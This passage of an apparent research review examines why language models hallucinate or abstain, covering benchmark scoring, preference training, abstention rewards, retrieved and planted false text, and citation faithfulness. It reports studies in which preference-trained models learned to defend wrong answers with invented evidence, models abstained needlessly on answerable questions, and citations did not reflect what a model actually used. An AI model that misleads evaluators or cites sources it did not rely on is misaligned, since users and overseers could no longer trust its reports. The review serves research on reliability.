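| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |

Even with the penalty, an overconfident model that puts its chance at 90% when the truth is 60% will answer and lose points.

The right penalty for an error depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If a benchmark hides its penalty, a model can't adjust to it, and developers can reasonably disagree about whether the penalty is right. The *Nature* version therefore proposes "open-rubric" evaluations, in which each question states how the test scores errors and abstentions. For example, a question might specify that an error loses 3 points, or equivalently that abstaining earns 75% of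 the credit. A good model should then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Kalai and colleagues want this in the main benchmarks, because separate hallucination tests already exist and few leaderboards include them.

The idea was tested on SimpleQA with four models and a simple safety check. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the check and then with it.

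| Model | Accuracy only, scoring not stated | Errors cost 1, scoring not stated | Errors cost 1, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would drop it. With a penalty, the check raises every model's score, even when the penalty is hidden, so that gain is not a reason to state the penalty. The last two columns give one reason to state it. Without the check, GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, just because the question mentioned the scoring.

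The check also performed slightly better when the question specified no penalty for errors, but in that condition Kalai and colleagues changed it so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This result shows that a developer could adapt such a check to a stated rule, but it is weaker evidence about whether abstaining is compatible with high accuracy.

Telling the models the penalty for an error did not make them abstain often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

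### Whether different scores would change products

The experiment shows which scores favour a safety check, but not that developers leave such checks out because of benchmark scores or would add them if the scores changed. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers use scores to choose data, methods and models throughout development. This is plausible, but they give no case in which a new scoring rule led to a different product.

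OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstains on most SimpleQA questions, while leaderboards still ranked models mainly by accuracy, so a developer can accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors. OpenAI's published rules for its models already rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Benchmarks therefore put less pressure on developers than the exam comparison implies. But GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate than o4-mini when both were instructed to guess (21.8% against 20.2%), so the usual test had understated its knowledge.

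Penalizing wrong answers in a test's score also doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain when it doesn't know. Anthropic's early 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below zero under the larger penalties described above. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 set a record of 57% accuracy on a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience in April 2026, but had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, so GPT-5.5 seldom abstained when it didn't know. The GPT-5.5 figures are second-hand, and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

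Users also rarely state how sure they want an assistant to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that abstains well when given a rule may not have one in ordinary use. And a company whose customers prefer an answer to "I don't know" has a reason to provide one, regardless of what benchmarks reward.

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. It reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no available answer, however good the search. A model that finds nothing useful still has to either guess or abstain.

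### Preference training and confident wording

Reinforcement learning from human feedback may add to the pressure from benchmarks to answer confidently. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then use its predictions to reward the assistant. If people or reward models favour a confident tone, the assistant will learn to use it.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached statements of high or low confidence to answers and found that reward models tended to prefer high confidence regardless of the answer's quality. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators a few minutes to judge models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After preference training, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted their wrong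 answers more often. On the reading questions, the models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

The second result is more worrying for anyone reading an assistant's advice, since it concerns the substance of an argument as well as its tone. But both results are about models from 2024 and earlier, and neither shows that preference training has to cause overconfidence. Leng and colleagues corrected much of the bias by adjusting the rewards, with little loss of performance. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training reduces some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and they report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. GPT-5-mini's many abstentions also show that a model can still often answer "I don't know" after modern post-training. The negative scores of the four larger models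 suggest that the problem has shrunk but still exists.

### Inside the model

An account of training incentives doesn't explain how a trained model arrives at a guess. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* by giving ten small open models from five families answerable and unanswerable questions, some with a passage of text and some without.

Nguyen and colleagues looked at each model's scores for the possible first tokens of its reply. They subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", from the highest among tokens that begin an answer. A positive difference predicts that the model will answer, and the sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

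The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so it partly reflected whether a question could be answered. But it was still positive for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, and the models answered those. This rate ranged from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

A model processes text in a stack of layers, each adding to the result of the layers before it. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer or abstain to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the total. The components that favour answering are concentrated in the earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining mostly act in the last fifth of the stack and often have too little effect to reverse what has built up. Strengthening the answering components tenfold almost eliminated needless abstentions, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions when the abstaining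 components were strengthened a thousandfold.

One finding complicates this picture of two opposing forces. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favour answering, the models answered more unanswerable questions. Those components also seem to carry the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

A small classifier that reads the components correctly decided whether to answer in 81% of cases, 12 percentage points more often than the models themselves, and it cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%. Some false answers to these questions therefore occur because the model doesn't use information it already has. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that have a correct answer, such as a real person's birthday, and its main models are much smaller than the leading assistants.

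### Rewarding abstention

If grading teaches models to guess, rewarding abstention should teach them to stop. Tests from 2026 show that it can, at a price.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and they varied the reward for "I don't know". When that reward was 0.3, one model, Qwen-3-4B, answered 10.3% of questions wrong, down from 32.5%. Its right answers fell almost as much, from 67.5% to 48% of questions, but 82% of the answers it gave were right, up from 67.5%. The test had only about 100 questions.

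The same reward made the other model, Granite, abstain on everything. Under this scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 65%. Granite was right less than half the time, so unless it could tell its good answers from its bad ones, its best policy was to abstain every time. A reward for abstaining changes how often a model answers, but can't by itself make it better at choosing when to answer.

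Teaching the model to abstain was harder on open-ended questions. On mathematics problems, rewards alone never taught Granite to abstain, because it almost never did so during training and so gave them almost nothing to reinforce. Jha and colleagues first had to teach it with examples. It then abstained on 39% of the problems, but it also gave fewer correct answers. This difficulty matters for advice, which is also open-ended.

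*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar problem in October with a larger model, Qwen3-14B. The study used a version of the rule above, in which answering improves the expected score only when confidence exceeds a stated threshold. If all of the model's sampled replies to a question are answers, a higher penalty lowers all their scores equally, so training does not favor one over another. The four training recipes it compared gave inconsistent results.

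Terven and colleagues had more success when they trained a separate model to judge whether an answer is right and let it decide whether the user sees the answer. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler filter based on the original model's own confidence showed answers to 20.2%, with 23.0% wrong. The advantage did not carry over well to NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google users, where 43% of the answers shown were wrong and the selector scored no better than never answering. The researchers marked answers by exact wording, and people who reviewed some of them found that this had rejected some right answers, so the true error rates are lower. The review didn't change the main comparison.

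Another option, which needs no training, is to explain the stakes in the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1 and an abstention would earn 0.4. They also asked for a confidence score and listed principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the time instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%.

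Zong and colleagues then made the model guess wherever it had abstained. The guesses showed that it had withheld 64% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given and 19% of the right ones, so its abstentions were far from random. But under that scoring rule, an answer is worth giving only when it has more than a 70% chance of being right, and only 64% of the answers the model gave were right, so it would have scored higher by never answering, like the four models in the *Nature* experiment.

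### From single answers to lists

All of this work concerns questions with one short answer. None of the studies tested answers that are lists, such as the likely impacts of a project, so what follows is an inference from the theory.

General statements are rarely false. A model can write "construction may disturb wildlife" about almost any wind farm without any information about the site. The statement has a nearly 100% chance of being right, so it would pass even a strict threshold. A penalty for errors therefore gives the model no incentive to check such statements, and may encourage more of them. "House prices nearby will fall by 10%" loses points if it is wrong, so it is safer to write "house prices may change", which is almost useless to the reader. Most of the twelve issues GPT-4 gave with AI in impact assessment were safe, general statements like this.

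Small chances of error add up over a list. If a list has twelve independent items and each has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all twelve are right is 0.9¹², or about 28%. On average, 1.2 of the items will be wrong, and the reader won't know which. For the whole list to have a 90% chance of being right, each item would need about a 99.1% chance.

Treating the errors as independent is a simplification, because they may share a cause, such as a mistaken assumption about the site. Errors with a shared cause tend to occur together, so more lists are entirely right and the lists with errors contain more of them. The average stays at 1.2 wrong items per list.

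Whether the model should answer under the scoring rule also depends on what counts as one answer. If the twelve items are scored separately with a threshold of 75%, the model should include them all, because each has a 90% chance of being right. If the list is scored as a single answer that is right only when every item is, its chance of being right is 28%, and the model should withhold all of it. Neither result seems right for a planner, who can use a list with one mistake but may face serious consequences if the mistake concerns the foundations or a protected species.

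Abstaining is also harder to notice in a list. A model can leave out a doubtful impact without any indication, and the planner can't tell whether it was doubtful, irrelevant or never considered. By contrast, when a model declines to give a birthday, the person who asked can see that the answer is missing and look elsewhere.

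## Controlled experiments: what retrieved text changes in an answer

To isolate the effect of retrieved text, researchers keep the model and the question the same and change only the text supplied with the question. Comparisons of assistants with and without search, on patients' questions or on users' own prompts, come close to ordinary use but can't isolate this effect. The assistant that searches may also run a different model or follow different instructions, and a live search can return different pages from one day to the next.

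### Sufficient context

A page can be about the right subject without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by defining the text supplied with a question as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in that text. "Plausible" here means only that it could be an answer, such as a place if the question asks where someone was born.

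Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A context that says he lives in Paris is insufficient, because Paris could be the city in France or the one in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend. A context is also insufficient if it is inconclusive or contradictory, for example if it contains two surveys that disagree about whether a hillside has bats.

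The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so a labeler can label a context without knowing the right answer. For example, a survey that wrongly reports no bats is sufficient context for the question of whether there are any.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand. They chose hard cases, in which an insufficient context often mentioned the person or place in the question. The context was sufficient to answer 63 of the questions and insufficient for the other 52. The table gives the percentage of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers in each group.

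| Model | Sufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

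All five models abstained much more often on questions where the text was insufficient, so they could partly tell when it was. But they still gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of those questions. Four of the five also got more than a tenth of the questions wrong when the text contained the answer, errors that better retrieval would not fix. The groups contain different questions, so some of the gap between them may come from one group being harder. The groups are also small, and a single answer in the insufficient group changes its percentages by about two points.

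On larger sets of questions, an LLM judge that had agreed with the human labels 93% of the time labelled the contexts as sufficient or insufficient. When the context was insufficient, the leading models still answered 35–62% of questions correctly. Often they could answer from their training alone, or had a fair chance of guessing because the question was yes-or-no. In other cases the text supplied one missing piece. For example, one context listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to draw on its training for which of them had been in a particular television series, and in what role.

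A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict which answers to withhold. Among the remaining answers, the share that were correct rose by 2–10%, though one model gained nothing on one set of questions. Even a correct answer that passes this filter may cite a page that supports only part of the claim, which is a problem for a reader who checks citations.

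### More right answers and fewer abstentions

The same study compared answers with and without supplied text. It reported full results for Mistral 7B, a small open model, on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

| Questions | Text supplied | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | No | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| Musique | Yes | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | No | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
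| HotpotQA | Yes | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

Retrieved text made Mistral much more accurate on both sets. On Musique, accuracy rose by 22 points, mostly because abstentions fell by 18 points; wrong answers fell by only four. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell by 16 points and abstentions rose slightly. So retrieved text doesn't always reduce abstention, and average accuracy doesn't show whether a gain came from fewer abstentions or fewer wrong answers.

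The drop in abstentions was larger for some leading models of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when given no retrieved text and on 18.6% when given some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that any text at all makes a model more confident.

Much of the drop in abstentions has a simpler explanation. Gemini's 100% abstention rate matches its result on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. A model without search should abstain on many of these, but the supplied pages were sufficient for 77% of the questions, so a good model should abstain far less once it has the pages. The exact size of the drops is also doubtful. If Claude's 52% is also for FreshQA, its abstentions and the right answers reported elsewhere in the paper add up to more than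 100%. The share of wrong answers given on insufficient text is better evidence of harm.

These models date from 2024. Later studies have used different tests, but they find both unsupported answers and needless refusals. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models given insufficient evidence still produced plausible but unsupported answers, especially when general knowledge seemed to be enough. The benchmark also measured needless abstention, where a model declines to answer although the text contains the answer. The rate was 25.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12.0% for a large Qwen3 model. Training that rewards guessing can't fully explain the behavior of a model that so often declines to answer when it could.

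### Answering only from the supplied text

How often a model abstains also depends on what the prompt tells it to do with the retrieved text. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B with an instruction to answer only from the supplied context and otherwise reply "Not enough information". The questions were about well-known people and places, and each condition had 147 runs.

| Text supplied | Right | Abstained | Neither |
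|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Three retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model did about six points worse with retrieval than without. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory, but when given retrieved passages that didn't answer the question, it replied that it didn't have enough information. When the passages were off-topic, it abstained every time, even though it could answer most of the questions without them.

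Accuracy alone understates how well retrieval did. If the answers in the last column were wrong, retrieval also cut errors from 24 to 15. When each right answer adds a point and each wrong answer subtracts one, both conditions score 99. With a larger penalty for wrong answers, retrieval scores higher.

The experiment is small, with 37 distinct questions and one compressed model that runs on a laptop. The condition without text also needed a different instruction, because a model can't be told to answer only from text it wasn't given. The questions were about famous facts, where retrieval adds least. The result probably wouldn't hold for obscure facts that the model has no way to recall, such as the number of bats on a particular hillside.

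Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested the instruction more fairly by keeping the text the same and changing one sentence of the prompt. The questions had three parts and were the kind people put to an adviser. For example, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. The reference material covered only some of the parts. The basic prompt called the model an advisory assistant and gave it the material. The stricter prompt also told it to answer only from the material and to say so when the material didn't cover part of the question.

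Under the basic prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material left out, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. The added sentence cut these rates to 0% and 6%, but Llama then failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, because Mohammadi checked them only against the material.

Mohammadi wrote all 30 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. But the rates still fell under grading by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 85% to 2% for Claude Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama. The grading is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

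The instruction therefore largely determines which failure appears. The model tends to fill gaps from memory if the prompt merely offers the text, and to omit facts it learned in training if the prompt restricts it to the text. Filling gaps is worse when the fact is local or recent, while omission is worse when the fact is well known. A question about a wind farm usually involves both kinds of fact.

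Developers of commercial systems seem to have made different choices about how often their systems should decline to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) found that three such systems were all 97–98% accurate when they answered. The one from CustomGPT.ai abstained on 11.1% of questions, OpenAI's on 3.3% and Google's on 0.2%. The systems differ in much more than their instructions, so this comparison can't show why their abstention rates differ.

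The wording of strict prompts also matters. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a prompt that described when a model should not answer increased abstention, with little loss of answers to questions the model should have answered.

### Text that is off target or false

Both instructions assume that a text that seems to answer the question does so correctly. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a text is true but concerns the wrong year, place or person. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, while the text gives the 2016 figure. Six open models chose among five options, including "insufficient information". For the off-target texts, Wang and colleagues counted only the questions that a model answered correctly without any text.

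| Text supplied | Outcome | Neutral prompt | Told to use only text that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but off target | Right | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| True but off target | Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| True but off target | Chose the answer in the text | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Correct and on target | Right | 98.7% | 91.3% |

With the neutral prompt, the models switched from the right answer to the wrong one supported by the off-target text 29% of the time. OLMo 2 raised that average by switching 73% of the time, while the other models ranged from 16% to 26%. The stricter instruction roughly halved the rate, but it also made the models abstain, as instructed, on most questions whose answers they knew. The loss in the last row is harder to defend because that text contained the right answer.

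When asked separately whether an off-target text applied to the question, the models correctly answered no in 62% of cases. Yet even on those questions, they picked the text's answer 20% of the time. A planner asking about bats in one valley could meet the same problem if an assistant finds a careful survey of the next valley.

Models have even more trouble with false text. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models the same questions with different passages and told them to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. When the passages lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. Setiawan then edited one passage to support a wrong answer, for instance by replacing the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. The models then answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted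 name, while only 3% were right.

The models were instructed to check whether the text was enough to answer the question, and a fluent false passage meets that test. Telling the models to reason first made little difference. A second check, which compared the answer with the one the model gave from memory, cut the rate to 13.3% but also rejected many correct answers.

Adding a correct passage alongside the false one helps, and it helps more when the correct passage comes first. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time when the correct text came first and 38.1% when the false text came first. Assistants commonly put search results into the prompt in order of rank, so an error on the top page could mislead the model more often than the same error on a lower-ranked page. Each text in the experiment was a single sentence placed after the question, so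 longer pages or another layout might give a different result.

### Confidence and calibration

Filters like the one Joren and colleagues built depend on a model's confidence, so it matters whether retrieved text makes that confidence more or less reliable. Ozaki, Kato and colleagues tested nine open models on multiple-choice medical questions in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024). They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose.

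For each question, the models received either an explanation of the correct answer, which came with the dataset, or three documents from unrelated questions, rather than the results of a real search. The table shows results for five of the models, with the documents placed between the question and the options. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy.

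| Model | Accuracy: no text | Explanation | Unrelated text | Calibration error: no text | Explanation | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 52% | 88% | 39% | 6 | 8 | 43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49% | 89% | 41% | 12 | 7 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60% | 93% | 45% | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% | 76% | 28% | 2 | 24 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 21% | 21% | 20 | 12 | 12 |

Useful text made four of these models far more accurate, but only Qwen2.5-14B also became better calibrated. Ozaki and colleagues write that the explanations improved calibration for Phi and the Qwen models, but this doesn't match their own figures for Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5-72B. A calibration error can also mean too little confidence. With the explanation, Llama 2 was right 76% of the time, but its average confidence was about 52%.

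Unrelated text had a more dangerous effect because it made Phi-3.5 less accurate but much more confident. The model assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 51% without any text and about 80% with three irrelevant documents. A rule that withholds answers below some confidence level would have caught many of the wrong answers given without text, but few of those given with irrelevant documents. This result directly supports, in one small model, Joren and colleagues' suggestion that any text can raise confidence.

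The result for Llama 3.1 70B looks like a fault in the set-up, since its accuracy fell to 21% whatever the document contained. All nine models are now old, and an explanation written for the correct answer is more helpful than most search results. The experiment shows that accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions, but it is a poor guide to the size of this effect in current assistants.

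### Quoting the evidence first

One remedy for a model that has trouble using a text is to make it copy out the relevant sentences before it answers. McGinness, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Highlighting Case Studies in LLM Literature Review of Interdisciplinary System Science*, tried this at Australia's national science agency. A researcher had already reviewed twelve papers on coordinated responses to crises and noted what helped or hindered them. The model did the same task on each paper twice, once finding supporting quotations before writing its answer and once answering directly.

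Human judges rated 69% of the answers accurate when the model quoted first and 72% when it answered directly. Quoting also increased the average length of the output from 213 tokens to 842. McGinness and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and trustworthiness, perhaps because finding quotations and answering at the same time overloads the model.

A three-point difference across twelve papers is too little evidence for that conclusion. The study reports no significance test, and the difference could easily be chance. The safer reading is that quoting first did not visibly improve accuracy with the GPT models of the time.

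Quotations also let a person check the answer. In a related case study, 2% of GPT-4 Turbo's quotations and 5% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's did not match the paper. A reader can find a genuine quotation in seconds with a text search. A person still has to judge whether the quotation supports the answer, because a model can copy a sentence perfectly and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Citations without the cited text

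A prompt can also cite a source without including its text, as when a user writes that a claim is true according to a particular author and journal. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, measured the effect of such citations alone. They attached a real or invented author, venue and year to each of about 110,000 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. An LLM judge then decided whether each model's response contained a false statement.

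Citations of either kind raised the average error rate across true and false claims for all seven models. The effect differed between true claims and false ones, as the table shows for invented citations.

| Model | Errors on true claims | Change from no citation, in points | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 | Fell |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 | Fell |
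| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 | Fell |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 | Rose |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 | Rose |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 | Rose |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 | No clear change |

Llama, GPT and Claude went against the trend on false claims, where a citation reduced Claude's errors by 6.5 points and Llama's by almost 14. An unfamiliar reference may make these three models more likely to reject a claim whether it is true or false, which would increase their errors on true claims and reduce them on false ones. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on both kinds of claim, so this can't explain their results.

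The judge gave only a yes or a no, so it is unclear how many of the errors on true claims were denials of the fact and how many were objections to a nonexistent source. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. But for general knowledge, where the effect was largest, the real citations came from papers in other fields and had nothing to do with the claim.

In Khurana and colleagues' own table, Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek made more errors on false claims with no citation (42% and 19%) than on true claims with an invented citation (see the table above). This contradicts their statement that a true claim with an invented citation was the worst condition for every model.

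The journal's prestige made no consistent difference. An invented article in a leading journal had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. Larger models were not reliably more resistant either. The format mattered more, and opening with "According to" the source was usually among the worst choices.

The paper goes too far in extending its warning to retrieval systems. In those systems the model has the text of the page and can compare it with the claim, while in this experiment it had only a name and a date. The experiment is more relevant to someone who pastes a reference into a chat and asks whether the claim is right.

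### Lists, detail and hedging

Nearly all these experiments score one short answer as right, wrong or withheld. They provide good evidence that supplied text changes correctness and abstention, and some evidence that it changes confidence, at least in older open models. When someone asks for the impacts of a project, the answer is a list, which can also change in length, specificity and caution. The experiments hardly measure these changes.

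Hedging has had the most attention, through Mohammadi's three-part questions. Once the models were told to stay within the material, most of their remaining errors were statements stronger than the source. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No". Where the material said that most programmes require a score of 6.5, a model answered that the score needed is 6.5. In an answer about a wind farm, the same error would turn "some studies found lower house prices" into "house prices will fall", with a citation to a page that nearly supports the claim.

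The measured rate of added or strengthened claims depends on the grader. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged them in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's, under the strict instruction. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged them in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Mohammadi labelled a sample of 30 parts by hand and agreed with the two judges on 20 and 22 of them. People and models agree much more easily on whether a question was answered than on whether the answer overstates its source.

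There are examples of missing items, but few counts of how often they occur. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, sorted the mistakes of a system they had built into sixteen types. When asked about two defendants' sentences, the system gave only one because the retrieved passages didn't include the other. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, it was given passages that didn't mention fundraising and answered that the company had raised nothing. A planner could get the same sort of answer about bats if the retrieved pages didn't mention them.

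Asking a model many questions at once may also cause errors. In another of McGinness and colleagues' case studies, GPT-4 answered ten questions about a paper either separately or all at once. The combined answers were jumbled, with some attached to the wrong question, and the expert stopped grading them after the first paper. The separate answers were better but required nearly ten times as much input. They also repeated one another's ideas because the model did not have access to its earlier answers.

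A direct test would be to ask one model for the impacts of the same wind farm with and without the relevant studies. The researchers would count the impacts in each answer, note which ones include a species, a place or a figure, and compare each hedge with the corresponding study. None of the experiments above did this, and the result is hard to guess. The studies could add impacts that the model would otherwise omit. They could also shorten the list if the search returned only pages about birds and the prompt restricted the model to those pages.

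## Controlled experiments: whether citations show where an answer came from

A citation can support a claim without being faithful, that is, without showing where the answer came from, because the model may have answered from memory. In a medical example from van Dort and Heuss's *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), a model recalls a drug interaction and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. If the document had wrongly denied the interaction, a model that relied on it would have repeated the mistake, while a model answering from memory would still have reported the interaction and might have cited the document anyway.

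Faithful and unfaithful citations look the same, so researchers change the documents and check how the answer and its citations change. If the citations are faithful, altering the relevant fact in a cited document should change the answer or how the model reaches it, and adding irrelevant material should not change the citations.

### Planting a few words in another document

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), the published version of their 2024 preprint, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues tested what happens when irrelevant material is present. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each.

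From each answer, the researchers took a short phrase, usually about four tokens long, for which the model had cited a source. They added the phrase to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it, asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document. For example, the model said that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited two passages. When the researchers added "that Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage alongside the original two.

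| Document that received the phrase | Trials | Phrase reappeared in the new answer | Model cited the doctored document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages leave out trials in which the phrase did not reappear. The paper's summary states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but that figure is the share of doctored documents that the model cited, not the share of its ordinary citations that were unfaithful. If all 702 trials count, the share falls to 39%. An extra citation also doesn't show that the original ones were unfaithful, because the model may have taken the actor's name from a genuine source and then cited every passage that contained it.

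A follow-up check suggests that few of the doctored documents contained enough information to answer the question. When the model was given only the doctored document, it reproduced the phrase in 14–21% of cases. But when it was given only the documents it had originally cited, it reproduced the phrase in well under half of cases, so its answers varied a good deal for reasons unrelated to the planted words.

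A test of one model, with one set of questions and one citation format, can show that matching words sometimes attract a citation, but not how often this happens in other assistants. When Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the citation moved to a relevant but uncited passage in 14% of cases on Natural Questions. The rates were 15% and 9% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 3% on web text. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the doctored passage had to replace the original source. Command R+ cited an average of three documents per statement and could add another, which probably explains part of the difference. Khan and Bhuyan also counted trials in which the phrase did not reappear.

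Khan and Bhuyan added a control that the original test lacked: they ran the same contexts without the planted words. When the passage came from an unrelated question, the models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 control cases, so the planted words caused nearly all the citations to such passages. It is less clear what a moved citation means, because the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the edited passage did contain the claim's words. Citing it could therefore count as following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan did not check by hand how often this reading applies. It seems strained in their own example, where adding "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot of a Batman cartoon was enough to attract the citation for who played the Joker in a film.

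Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than that model, and one did slightly worse on web text. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points, but could have missed a smaller one. The agents had to use supplied passages instead of searching for their own. The result still makes sense, because a reward for the final answer gives a model no reason to choose the right citation.

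### Changing a fact in the documents

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested the other condition in *Cited but Unused*. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had used its memory.

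Among answers that gave one date or the other, the share that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. In the four models larger than 1.5 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same rate as for claims taken from the passages.

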